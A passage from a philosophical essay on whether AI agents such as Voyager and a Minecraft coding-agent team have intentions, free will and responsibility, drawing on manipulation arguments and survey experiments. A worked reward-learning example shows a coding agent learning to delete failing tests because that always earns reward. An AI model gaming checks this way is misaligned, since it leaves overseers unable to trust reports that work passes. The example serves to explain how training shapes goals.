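The coding agent also works on ordinary software, and it brought knowledge from elsewhere into Minecraft. To locate the dragon's portal, janesick threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded the direction each one flew and calculated where the two lines crossed, which was 43 metres from the right room. The agents also diagnosed the causes of their failures and wrote safeguards against leftover code, as a programmer would. This is enough for the moderate standard, though the agents probably learned most of this knowledge in training.

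How the team handled the crystals gives us some reason to doubt that it would meet the strict one. The crystals heal the dragon, and Minecraft guides cover this, so the model had very probably come across the fact in training. Yet the team lit the portal about 13 hours into the run and did not act on the fact until about hour 21. The dragon killed them 69 times in total. The model may have had the information but, like Ben's knowledge that the bridge was closed, it did not come to mind when it was needed. Nobody reminded the team, so we can't tell whether a reminder would have helped.

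The run also had only one objective, so it can't show whether the agents could use the same facts for unrelated goals.

### The results side by side

| Check | Voyager | Spitenik | Gemini 4 Argon coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | **Yes.** It corrected its mistake about the axe and chose tasks to suit its goal. | **Yes**, in a thin sense. It has to track its target and act to reach it. | **Yes.** The agents checked claims against events and pursued the dragon. |
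| Intentions | **Yes**, but only for the current task, which it dropped after four failures. | **Unclear.** A plan and a ready-made rule could produce the same flight. | **Yes.** The agents kept their aims for hours and found new means. |
| Generality, moderate standard | **No.** It could act only in Minecraft. | **No.** Its model is today's drones, which can't use what they know outside their missions. | **Yes.** It does software work and used geometry and programming skills in a game. |
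| Generality, strict standard | **No**, for the same reason. | **No**, for the same reason. | **Unclear.** The team was slow to use what it probably knew, and had one objective. |
| Alternatives | **Yes.** It chose different tasks in different circumstances. | **Unclear.** We don't know whether it compares options. | **Yes.** The agents avoided death until they had a reason to die. |
| Control | **Yes.** Changing its task changed what it made. | **Unclear.** Nobody can experiment on a fictional drone. | **Unclear.** Actions fitted plans, but nobody changed a plan to see what would follow. |

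List's conditions don't include domain-generality. If we leave it out, Voyager meets every other condition, and Martela's conclusion about it holds. If we require the moderate standard, Voyager fails, and the coding agent is the only one of the three that could qualify, provided it passes a test of control.

Requiring the strict standard changes only the coding agent's entry, from "yes" to "unclear", because Voyager and Spitenik have already failed. No system in the table would then clearly have the capacity. I argued earlier that this standard is too demanding. Someone who disagrees should conclude that Martela was wrong about Voyager and that nobody yet knows whether the coding agent has the capacity.

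### Whether an LLM is the right kind of thing to be an agent

Some philosophers would object to the table because they doubt that these systems are agents. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) starts from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. It is not up to a Mars rover whether to explore, because people have already decided that.

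They argue that what an agent does always depends on its history, the range of things it can do and its surroundings, and that its actions must change these in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For instance, a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the LLMs of the time were not agents, because people prepared them for particular uses and decided what they should learn. Even Coscientist, an LLM system that could search the web and carry out chemical reactions in a laboratory, seemed to them more like a tool. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier also questions whether LLMs are agents, but rejects Luciano Floridi's description of them as free of intelligence.

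But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil made an exception for the "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. These were characters in a simulated town who made plans based on their past experiences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could count as genuine agents inside the simulation, though they doubted that the design would work as well outside it.

It seems Voyager should be treated the same way. Its record of past tasks gave it a history, its library expanded what it could do, and it set itself new goals in pursuit of the one it was given. The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat GPT-4 alone as an agent, but a much weaker reason to deny that Voyager was an agent within Minecraft.

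The coding agents fit the model better still. They started as copies of the same system with the same general instructions, but they took on different roles and built up different experiences. They also learned from each other. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later used a function containing the fix, across a total of 655 programs. But Minecraft is a closed world, so this success does not answer the doubt about what would happen outside one.

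### Whether the machine acts alone

A different problem is that, on Nyholm's view, such machines act only in collaboration with people, so Spitenik would be one participant in a killing that also involved whoever sent it.

The description fits the Minecraft team less well. The researchers chose the objective, watched the run and could have stopped it, but they contributed nothing during its 27 hours. Similarly, if a man hires a builder, leaves him to work and stays reachable by phone, we would still say that the builder built the wall.

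It fits some other long tasks better. Suppose an engineer uses a team of coding agents to translate a large program into another programming language. She sets the goal, divides the work and approves the results, while the agents choose how to translate each part and repair what breaks. The agents may then have intentions about the parts but none about the project as a whole. The engineer, or perhaps the engineer and the software together, would be the agent that intends to translate the program.

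Accepting this would not change any of the answers in the table. A junior employee whose manager approves every decision still has beliefs, forms intentions and chooses among options, even if she didn't choose the project or its goal.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, puts more weight on that last point. It argues that current AI systems have at most "functional autonomy" because they can't revise their ultimate ends in the light of values. The employee could conclude that the project was wrong and resign. Voyager could choose any task in pursuit of discovery, but it couldn't assess whether discovery was worth pursuing. The coding agents' instructions left them free to decide how to defeat the dragon, and nothing in DeepMind's account suggests that they considered not defeating it.

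## Whether intentions given by designers can be the agent's own

Even if a later coding agent considered whether to drop its objective and passed every other check, many people would still say that it only carries out what its makers put into it. Calì (2023), in *The cognitive capacity of free will*, lists a similar point among the differences between machines and people, saying that a machine does not decide what activities it performs. Calì also quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who accepts that engineers could build a system to operate according to moral values but says that this would not give the system any grounding for them.

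Taken literally, the complaint is false even of the Minecraft agents. The researchers gave them an objective, but nobody told them to jump into the void. The complaint must therefore be about goals:

1. An artificial agent forms its intentions in order to satisfy goals that its designers gave it.
2. An agent that acts to satisfy goals someone else gave it does not act freely.
3. So an artificial agent does not act freely.

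The second premise is too strong as it stands. A doctor may care about sick people because her parents raised her to, but few of us would conclude that she doesn't treat her patients freely. A defender of the premise has to explain why getting a goal from a designer is worse than getting one from a parent. The best attempts come from manipulation arguments, which philosophers developed with people in mind.

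### Diana and the zygote

Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She makes a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman called Mary, arranging its atoms so that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best, and does it. He is well informed, and nobody coerces him. If he has any values he could not give up, they do not help motivate the act.

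Alfred Mele published this example in 2006. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument Mele based on it:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
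3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not accept the conclusion himself, because he is undecided about the first premise.

Fischer thinks our reaction to Ernie depends on where the story begins. Suppose an ordinary couple conceive Ernie by accident, although they used contraception. It plainly makes no difference to his responsibility for what he does at thirty that his parents didn't intend to have him. Suppose instead that they did intend to, or that they hoped for a particular kind of child, or even that they conceived him when they did so that he would perform that act at thirty. Fischer can't see how any of these changes would make Ernie less responsible, and in the last case the parents do what Diana did. We may decide that nobody in a deterministic universe is free if we start with Diana, but that Ernie is free if we start with the parents. Fischer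 calls this a stalemate because we have no reason from the argument to start with one rather than the other.

*Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) distinguishes four ways to understand the zygote argument and concludes that none of them threatens compatibilism. *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* rejects the argument's second premise.

Which premise a compatibilist rejects matters a great deal for machines. Fischer's reply, that Ernie is free, would also defend a designed agent's freedom against the argument. A compatibilist could instead say that Ernie is unfree because Diana had a plan for him, whereas nobody had a plan for the rest of us. This would defend human freedom but leave a designed agent's freedom in doubt, because its makers do have plans for it.

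### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom argues from four cases that progress in stages from manipulation to ordinary life. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons. He reasons about it, wants to act on the desire that moves him, and could have responded to other reasons in other circumstances, so he meets the main compatibilist conditions for free action. The cases differ in what determines his decision, and each has a rough counterpart among artificial agents.

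| Case | What determines Plum's decision | A similar artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. | An operator alters the agent's internal activity just before it chooses. |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. | Engineers write the agent's goals into its code. |
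| 3 | His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist. | Trainers reward some behaviour, and the agent acquires goals as a result. |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe made him like this, and nobody planned it. | An agent comes together by chance. |

IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises a version of the first case in which Plum would not have killed White if the neuroscientists had left him alone. The argument then goes as follows:

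1. Plum is not morally responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 could make him responsible in Case 2. The same is true of Cases 2 and 3, and of Cases 3 and 4.
3. So he is not responsible in Case 4.
4. The best explanation is that, in all four cases, factors beyond his control determine what he does.
5. So nobody is responsible for anything that factors beyond their control determine.

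Kristin Mickelson divides arguments of this kind into three steps. The counterexample step presents someone who meets a compatibilist's conditions for free will but seems unfree. The generalisation step concludes that no set of conditions a person could meet in a deterministic universe would be enough for free will, and the explanation step gives the reason.

One could deny that Case 1 is a counterexample. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that pressing the button interferes so badly with Plum's agency that he doesn't act intentionally at all. On this view he is more like Davidson's climber, whose own thoughts made him lose his grip. This reply is plausible when someone interferes in the middle of a decision, and it would apply equally to an operator who did this to a coding agent. But it gives no reason to doubt that Plum acts intentionally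 in Cases 2 and 3, the cases that resemble programming and training.

### What training does and does not settle

Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do, but the designers of an artificial agent rarely know what it will do. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) defines such agents by the objectives they pursue. Because the agents learn how to pursue these objectives, even their designers often find their behaviour difficult to predict.

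A rule for learning from rewards shows how this happens. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, gives it in this form:

Δrᵢ = a · rᵢ · (ρᵢ − ρ̂)

Here rᵢ is how often the agent makes response i, ρᵢ is the reward for that response, ρ̂ is the agent's average reward over all its responses, and a sets the speed of learning. The agent comes to make a response more often if that response earns more than the average, and less often if it earns less.

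Suppose trainers reward a coding agent whenever a program passes its tests. When a test fails, the agent does one of three things. Its average reward is (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.58. If a is 0.5, one round of learning has these effects:

| Response to a failing test | How often before | Reward | How often after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 60% | 0.6 | 60.6% |
| Rewrite the whole function | 30% | 0.4 | 27.3% |
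| Delete the test | 10% | 1.0 | 12.1% |

Deleting the test always earns the reward, because a test that no longer exists can't fail. If training continues this way, the agent will end up deleting every failing test. The trainers never asked for this and may be horrified. They chose what to reward, and the training rule strengthened whatever behavior earned it.

So a trained agent is less like Ernie than the complaint suggests, but this doesn't answer the complaint. A critic can agree that the designers didn't choose the agent's acts and still hold that the designers are the source of its goals, even goals they didn't want. Fischer's argument also makes foresight look irrelevant to freedom. If Ernie can be free although Diana foresaw everything he would do, then a designer's failure to foresee what an artificial agent will do isn't what makes the agent free.

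### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered values

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots might not be responsible even if they had every capacity that critics say responsibility requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on their own values, because it matters how they got these capacities. Roboticists cannot answer this argument by promising to build a missing capacity into the next model, as they can with the common objection that current robots lack some capacity needed for responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) develop the argument further in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* and conclude that no product of engineering can have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

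They rely on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann does and, on reflection, approves of her new life completely. The two women's present states of mind are alike in every relevant way, but Mele says that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, we can't tell whether someone is autonomous from her present state of mind alone.

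This is a historical view of autonomy. On a structural view, such as Frankfurt's account of desires about desires, autonomy depends only on how an agent's attitudes fit together and guide its actions now.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply the historical view to robots using Mele's account of compulsion. Someone is compelled to have a value if her own psychology prevents her from getting rid of it. Unless she arranged this herself, the value is not authentically hers. A robot needs some objective from the start, such as a reward function to maximise, to act or learn at all. Engineers install this objective and the robot cannot get rid of it, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot's responsibility for anything it does on that basis is undermined. Learning does not change this, because the original objective guides the learning.

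One problem is that the reward function may not be part of the finished agent. When trainers reward the coding agent for passing tests, the training software calculates the rewards, and the agent can run without that software afterwards. After training, the agent may have the goal of making tests pass, or some other goal that happened to earn rewards. To apply the argument, we would have to find a goal in the agent itself and show that the agent could not give it up.

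People also have values that they can't give up. A father may be unable to stop caring about his daughter, and he didn't make himself this way, yet it would be strange to say that he doesn't feed her freely. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the objection that genes and upbringing program people too. They answer that only a certain kind of determination undermines autonomy, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to the way people normally acquire their characters. But they also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. Evolution could therefore have compelled the father to care about his daughter, just as engineers compel a robot to pursue its objective. They could reply that the father has many other values, some of which he reached by reflection, whereas everything a robot does can be traced to its original objective. That may be true of a simple robot, but it would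 have to be shown for a more complex one.

### Whether the agency belongs to the designer

Another version of the complaint is that the machine's agency is really its designer's. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) compares this with the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, which Keshet illustrated with the thermometer. Just as the thermometer's reading gets its meaning from us, a machine's actions would be an extension of its designer's actions.

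Berkich examines an argument that Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker held that agents must be able to form intentions, that forming an intention requires a first-person perspective, and that no machine can have such a perspective because machines only transform their input according to rules. In her view, no amount of information about oneself from the outside is enough for thinking of oneself as "I".

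Berkich replies that an agent can have intentions without a concept of itself. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds. To have an intention, he only has to believe that climbing will get him away, and climb. Baker herself later accepted that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where its bone is without having a concept of itself.

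Berkich also thinks the argument depends on too simple a picture of programming. He describes a toy car steered by notches on the edge of a plastic disc inside it, so whoever cuts the notches decides where the car will go. We could add a sensor and let the disc cut new notches when the car meets an obstacle. We could also let the car keep discs that work and throw out those that leave it stuck, or give it a disc that makes other discs. In the end, nobody has written the program that steers the car. Berkich's real example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which mapped the ground ahead and compared possible routes. He thinks they formed intentions of the crudest sort, but adds that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

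This is a good reply to the claim that a machine can do only what its programmer already worked out. It leaves open the question about goals, because mission control told the rovers where to go. The driving could still be their own, since a taxi driver also goes where her passengers ask. But she has her own reasons for accepting passengers, such as paying the rent, and the rovers had no reasons of their own for going anywhere.

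### Farnsworth's demand for a self-made agent

Farnsworth, a biologist, would say that the rovers lack something more basic than wages. He defines free will partly by goals that the agent sets and maintains internally, and he thinks a goal counts as internal only if a real boundary separates the agent from everything else. To have that boundary, the agent must be what he calls a "Kantian whole", in which each part exists only because the whole does. A metal case isn't enough. His standard example is a bacterial cell. It takes in raw materials from outside, but its own chemical reactions make the parts that keep those reactions going.

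People gathered the materials for a Mars rover, assembled them and gave the rover a goal. Farnsworth considers the rover alone an extension of us, like a very sophisticated hammer, though the rover and its human design team together might count as a whole of the right kind. He says living organisms are the only systems known to meet all his conditions. He doesn't think meeting them requires consciousness, and quite simple organisms may qualify if they can learn.

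He also distinguishes levels of will. A bacterium that swims towards glucose has a goal but can't choose how to pursue it. If it could adjust how it swam according to a plan it had made, it would have a second level, and Farnsworth would call its free will "deep". However many levels an agent has, it must judge its choices at each level by a goal from the level above. The highest goal has to come from chance, natural selection or design, and Farnsworth accepts that no agent, human or otherwise, freely chooses it.

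That concession makes it hard to see why self-construction matters so much. The bacterium didn't choose to pursue survival and reproduction any more than the rover chose to explore Mars. The bacterium benefits from many of the things it pursues, whereas the rover's discoveries benefit us. But a nurse may spend her life pursuing goals that mainly benefit other people, and her intentions are no less her own. A patient kept alive by a dialysis machine that other people built can still decide freely how to spend the afternoon. Farnsworth has described something important about living things, but it seems to be a condition for looking after oneself rather than for making choices.

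### Two robots with the same goals

We can test the main replies to these arguments on two imaginary robots. A firm designs the first to look after an orchard. This robot wants a large crop, cares somewhat about wildlife, and can question either goal in light of the other. The second robot forms by chance, when a storm throws scrap metal together and a power surge fills its blank memory, and it is identical to the first in every detail. Both robots work in orchards, and both decide to leave the fallen apples for the birds.

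A defender of the structural view would say that the two robots are equally free, because each acts on its own intentions in the same way. This seems right. If only the accidental robot were free, a firm could free its robots by rolling dice to choose their goals. In a similar example from Fischer, a random-number generator determines whether a machine at a fertility clinic implants a certain zygote in Mary. Fischer then replaces the machine with Diana, who has detailed plans for the child, and sees no reason to think the child is any less responsible.

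Hakli and Mäkelä's argument doesn't favour the accidental robot either, because that robot can't get rid of its basic goals any more than the designed one can, and they say that compulsion doesn't require an agent who compels. Farnsworth would reject both robots, because neither made itself. So although the original complaint was about designers, these two arguments would count just as strongly against a robot without a designer.

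The designed robot's history might even count in its favour. To explain how a model can be mistaken, Goldstein and Levinstein used a theory on which a state represents something partly because selection preserved it for doing so. Nothing selected the accidental robot's states, so on that theory the accidental robot might have no beliefs or desires at first.

Beth is still a problem for the structural view, since she matches Ann now but seems less free. But the dean destroyed values Beth had chosen after years of reflection, whereas the designed robot had no earlier values for the firm to destroy. If a thief reprogrammed the robot to strip the orchard and sell the fruit, it would be in Beth's position, and we could reasonably say its new intentions were not its own. Mele would go further, because he also imagines a devil who creates someone with compelled values already in place. Our reaction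 to that person is much less clear than our reaction to Beth, so it seems safer to accept a limited historical condition that rules out overriding an agent's existing values but not giving an agent its first ones.

Another reply is that people don't choose their genes or their upbringing. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, argues that our lack of control over our own zygotes undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions. The accidental robot is like us in that nobody planned its character, and the designed robot is like a child with very ambitious parents. Like us, neither robot created itself. Mickelson argues that this lack of self-creation, not determinism, explains why Diana's victim is unfree. If so, both robots are unfree, and so is everyone else. The reply therefore gives machines the same standing as people, but it doesn't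 show that either is free. Pereboom would accept it, because his argument is meant to show that we are no better off than Plum.

Finally, an agent might make its goals its own by revising them. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to question his work, and he eventually becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this, but the orchard robots could do something similar. Suppose each of them learns that a spray it uses to increase the crop is killing the birds, and its concern for the birds leads it to give up the spray and eventually the aim of a record crop. It has then used one of its goals to revise another. It could later question its concern for birds too, but it could not question all its goals at once, because it would have nothing left to judge them by.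 Jebari and Lundborg's view that new desires come only from old ones or from outside implies the same limit. The mercenary also faced this limit, since he must have cared about something when he began to doubt his work.

This reply again treats the two robots alike, but it supports the case for imaginary systems better than the case for existing ones. An agent that stops using a spray because its makers wrote an exception for birds hasn't revised its goals. We could test whether an agent can do so by giving it an unexpected reason to doubt one of its goals and seeing whether it changes its later plans in other settings too.

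The robots could easily come to differ if the firm can change its own robot's goals by remote control and nobody has access to the other one. If the firm never uses this power, it is like Black in Frankfurt's example, who watches Jones but doesn't intervene. If the firm uses it whenever the robot is about to make a decision the firm dislikes, the robot is in Plum's position in Case 1. So for a real agent, it matters more who can interfere with its decisions now than who built it.

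### What follows for free will and for responsibility

On List's account, the designed robot has free will if it meets his three conditions, none of which concerns where its goals came from. He treats free will as a descriptive notion, which helps explain what an agent does, and responsibility as a normative one. We can say that the robot left the apples because it wanted to feed the birds, and that it could have collected them, without deciding whether it deserves praise.

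Much of the case against designed agents is about responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that robots can't be morally responsible, and Pereboom's premises are about whether Plum is to blame. List could accept Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion and still say that a robot has free will. Mele's first premise, that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, is harder for him to accept. To keep his account, he has to agree with Fischer that Ernie acts freely.

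The two questions can have different answers for organisations. People create companies for their own purposes and write the rules by which the companies make decisions. Hakli and Mäkelä take this as a reason not to hold an organisation responsible in its own right, and base their argument about robots partly on the comparison with organisations. List draws the same comparison but thinks that a well-organised group can meet his conditions for free will. He cites Kendy Hess, who goes further, arguing that companies act from their own "actional springs" and are morally responsible for what they do.

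The historical view of responsibility is also open to dispute. Zárdai argues that an artificial agent could be morally responsible even if it were fully determined, provided its capacities were very like a human adult's. On that view, an orchard robot that poisons a neighbour's bees is not responsible if it can't understand why this is wrong, whatever its origin. If it could understand this as well as we do, its origin would not excuse it.

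The firm could still be to blame even if the robot had free will, just as an employer who tells a worker to spray near the hives may be to blame even if the worker freely does it. But it is harder to blame designers for something they could neither foresee nor control, and Hakli and Mäkelä point out that with learning machines, no person or group may have had the necessary knowledge and control. The firm can still be responsible for releasing a robot whose behaviour it knew it couldn't predict.

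## Whether consciousness is required, and what people's intuitions show

The orchard robot stopped using its spray because the spray was killing birds. But it may have felt nothing about the birds or anything else. If so, it lacks phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be that robot.

Some people think a robot could have free will without conscious experience. In their view, free will requires only that the robot weigh its reasons, settle on a plan and carry it out as we would. Other people think that nothing is really chosen without experience. They think the outcome doesn't matter to such a robot, so it hasn't made a decision in the sense we care about.

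Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, quote compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics who all say that free will requires consciousness. They complain that few of these writers explain why. They looked for an explanation by asking students what they thought of some imaginary robots.

### Humanlike robots with and without experience

Later work built on an experiment that the philosopher Joshua Shepherd published in 2015. He asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Some participants read that the robots actually feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the robots do none of these things. Participants then read about a robot called Sal that found a wallet and either stole it or returned it. Those who had read that the robots were conscious tended to call Sal free and responsible, while those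 who had read the opposite tended not to.

The first experiment by Nahmias and colleagues had a final sample of 324 students at Georgia State University. Some read about humans, and the rest about robots that only something like an X-ray could distinguish from humans. In both versions, Taylor yells when a car door slams on a hand, Kelly frees a dog's trapped paw, and Ryan hesitates for a minute between two cereals. Some of the robots could learn, while others came with everything they needed already programmed.

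The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight statements measured whether the students thought the robots had free will, for example that the robots can make choices, could do otherwise, and control their actions. Others covered moral responsibility, emotions, sensations, reasoning and the understanding of other minds.

The students rated the robots lower than the humans on every measure, although both behaved identically. The published statistics imply that the free will ratings differed by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. But the robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so many students seem to have been unsure about them.

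Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences also credited them with more free will. But these students were grouped by their own views rather than at random, and they also rated the robots higher on everything else. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with a final sample of 278 students, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions. The other two read that the robots process information and do everything humans do "in just the same ways", but only appear to feel and see. Within each pair, one group read a version in which the robots learn and the other read a version in which they are programmed.

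| What the students rated | F(1, 274) | Effect of calling the robots conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 3.89 | Higher (p = .05) |
| Moral responsibility | 0.80 | No clear difference |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and anger | 13.73 | Higher (p < .001) |
| Guilt, pride, caring and similar | 6.89 | Higher (p < .01) |
| Sensations | 22.03 | Higher (p < .001) |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.55 | No clear difference |
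| Understanding of minds | 2.36 | No clear difference |

An F value compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, so we would expect a value near 1 if the description had no effect. The result for free will is on the usual borderline for statistical significance. Nahmias and colleagues show the average ratings only in a graph, but in their analysis the free will ratings differed by 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

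Calling the robots conscious made them seem only slightly freer. The gap between robots and humans in the first experiment was about six times as large as this effect. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different descriptions, but it suggests that people have doubts about robots that a sentence about consciousness doesn't remove.

Those doubts may have little to do with programming. In both experiments, it made no discernible difference whether the robots were described as learning or as fully programmed. This is some evidence against the view that people deny robots free will because a designer decided what they would do. However, the researchers suspect that the students may still have pictured the robots as programmed, whatever the description said.

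### Guilt counted for more than smell

Nahmias and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to investigate why the conscious robots seemed freer. This method divides an effect among its possible routes. We calculate the effect through each route by multiplying how much the description changed a rating, such as the one for sensations, by how much the free will rating rose with each point of that rating.

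| Possible route | Change due to the description | Rise in free will per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, pride, caring and similar | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.30, nearly the whole difference of 0.31. The description had its largest effect on whether students believed that the robots have sensations, such as really smelling their food, but this belief had almost no effect on whether they thought the robots have free will. Students who came to believe that the robots feel guilt often changed their minds about the robots' freedom.

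This is suggestive, but the experiment randomised only the description. A student might have first decided that the robots were free, and then attributed guilt to them because free agents feel guilty when they do wrong. Other research suggests that judgements about freedom can affect judgements about consciousness, because people ascribe less consciousness to an agent when they learn that earlier events fully determined its behaviour. The guilt measure also included statements about whether the robots care what happens to themselves and others, and caring is central to the researchers' preferred explanation.

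A better test would vary the two kinds of experience separately. One group would read about a robot that sees colours and hears music but has no emotions, and another about a robot that has emotions but no such sensations. If emotion is what matters, readers should judge the second robot to be freer.

### The capacity to care

Nahmias and colleagues propose that a free agent must be able to care about what it chooses. They argue that an agent can care only if it can feel disappointed when a choice turns out badly and satisfied when one turns out well. It probably also has to foresee these feelings while deciding. Because many choices affect other people, the agent must also be capable of feelings such as gratitude and guilt.

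The proposal combines two older ideas. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson argued that freedom and responsibility depend on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we direct at people who treat us badly or well. The second idea concerns what a person cares about. Frankfurt turned to this after writing about desires about desires, and Chandra Sripada developed it into a theory. For Sripada, our cares are basic motives that give rise to many of our other desires. We want to keep our cares and would feel a loss if they changed. They also shape our emotions, so a man who cares about children in Sudan may despair when things go badly for them.

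This claim is more specific than the claim that free will requires consciousness. On this view, a creature that saw colours but never cared about anything would be conscious but not free. The proposal therefore explains why the students gave so little weight to sensations.

Strawson's theory explains the students' answers about responsibility less well. It is about responsibility as much as freedom, so if the students had been thinking along his lines, they should have held the conscious robots more responsible too. They didn't, whereas Shepherd's participants did. Nahmias and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on responsibility are inconsistent.

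### Choice without a soul

Other experiments suggest that people mainly ask whether an agent can choose. Brown University (2014) describes one by Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle, in which 197 volunteers judged seven acts of rule-breaking. Depending on the group, the rule-breaker was an ordinary human, a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot.

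The researchers chose these characters to separate two ideas of free will. If people think free will comes from a soul, they should attribute more of it to the human who lacks control than to the robot. If they think it is a capacity for intentional choice, they might attribute more to the robot. Judgements of free will and blame varied with the capacity for choice and had little to do with souls. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) add that the agent's capacity to choose affects how people judge an immoral act, while their general belief in free will has little or no effect.

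Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, in *Ordinary people think free will is a lack of constraint* (2018), reached a similar conclusion from four experiments. Participants rated free will as high unless something impaired a person's ability to choose or prevented her from acting as she wished.

These findings fit List's account well, but they don't show that people think choice is possible without experience. When Vonasch and colleagues presented scientific scenarios that might seem to disprove free will, ratings fell because participants thought the scenarios limited *conscious* choice. Many people may assume that anyone who chooses is conscious, since everyone they have seen choosing was. Shepherd and Nahmias tried to break that assumption, but they may have only partly succeeded.

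People also seem to judge machines mostly by results and humans more by their intentions, a conclusion that *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports from more than eighty earlier experiments. This might explain why calling a robot conscious did not make it seem more responsible, because someone judging only the damage has no reason to ask what the robot felt. In another set of experiments, people blamed robots for harm more than they blamed other machines because they saw robots as more like agents. When the robots and the other machines seemed equally capable of experience, there was no sign that experience affected the blame.

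Five- to seven-year-olds attributed the ability to choose about equally to a robot and to a human child, but in moral situations they thought the robot had less freedom to act differently. They may have thought that someone built the robot to be good, or that it has to obey its owner. Neither reason has much to do with whether the robot has conscious experience.

In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked the most direct question about a real kind of machine. Participants read about John, who was sitting in his autonomous vehicle. In one version, John wasn't touching the steering wheel, and participants judged whether the vehicle acted freely. In the other, he was touching it, and they judged whether John acted freely. They attributed more free will to John than to the vehicle.

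This tells us very little about machines in general. The study used a convenience sample of only 25 people, and Astobiza himself advises caution. The two versions also differed in who was steering, so participants may only have been reporting who was in control. The study was also about a self-driving car, which is a poor stand-in for an agent that talks and makes plans.

None of these experiments was about LLMs. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI, but someone could think that a chatbot has feelings but doesn't make choices, or the reverse. A useful survey would describe the same coding agent to everyone, vary the description of its conscious experience, and ask separately whether the agent chose, whether it could have done otherwise, and whether it deserves blame.

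### What participants may have heard

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "conscious". Sytsma and Snater list its dictionary senses in *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, and these include "deliberate; intentional" as well as being aware of what one is doing. A conscious effort, for example, is one made on purpose. A participant who reads that a robot isn't conscious might therefore conclude that it never does anything on purpose, and so naturally deny that it has free will.

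Shepherd told participants that the non-conscious robots do not consciously deliberate, which encouraged them to assume that these robots don't reason. Nahmias and colleagues better avoided this problem by saying that both kinds of robot behave in the same ways, and their students rated the two about equally for reasoning and reflection. This difference may explain why Shepherd found an effect on responsibility and they didn't. A supposed lack of reasoning is unlikely to explain the smaller effect they found on free will.

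The way a writer describes a robot's behaviour, such as saying that it "wanted" to reach the door, can also affect how much people blame it. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with short stories. When a story described a robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not rate its actions as any more intentional.

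Questions about determinism have similar problems. List cites a 2025 paper by Carstensen and colleagues as evidence that people think a free choice requires more than one possible course of action. The paper's title gives its conclusion, that dualists (who think the mind is non-physical) and physicalists (who don't) agree that free will is incompatible with determinism.

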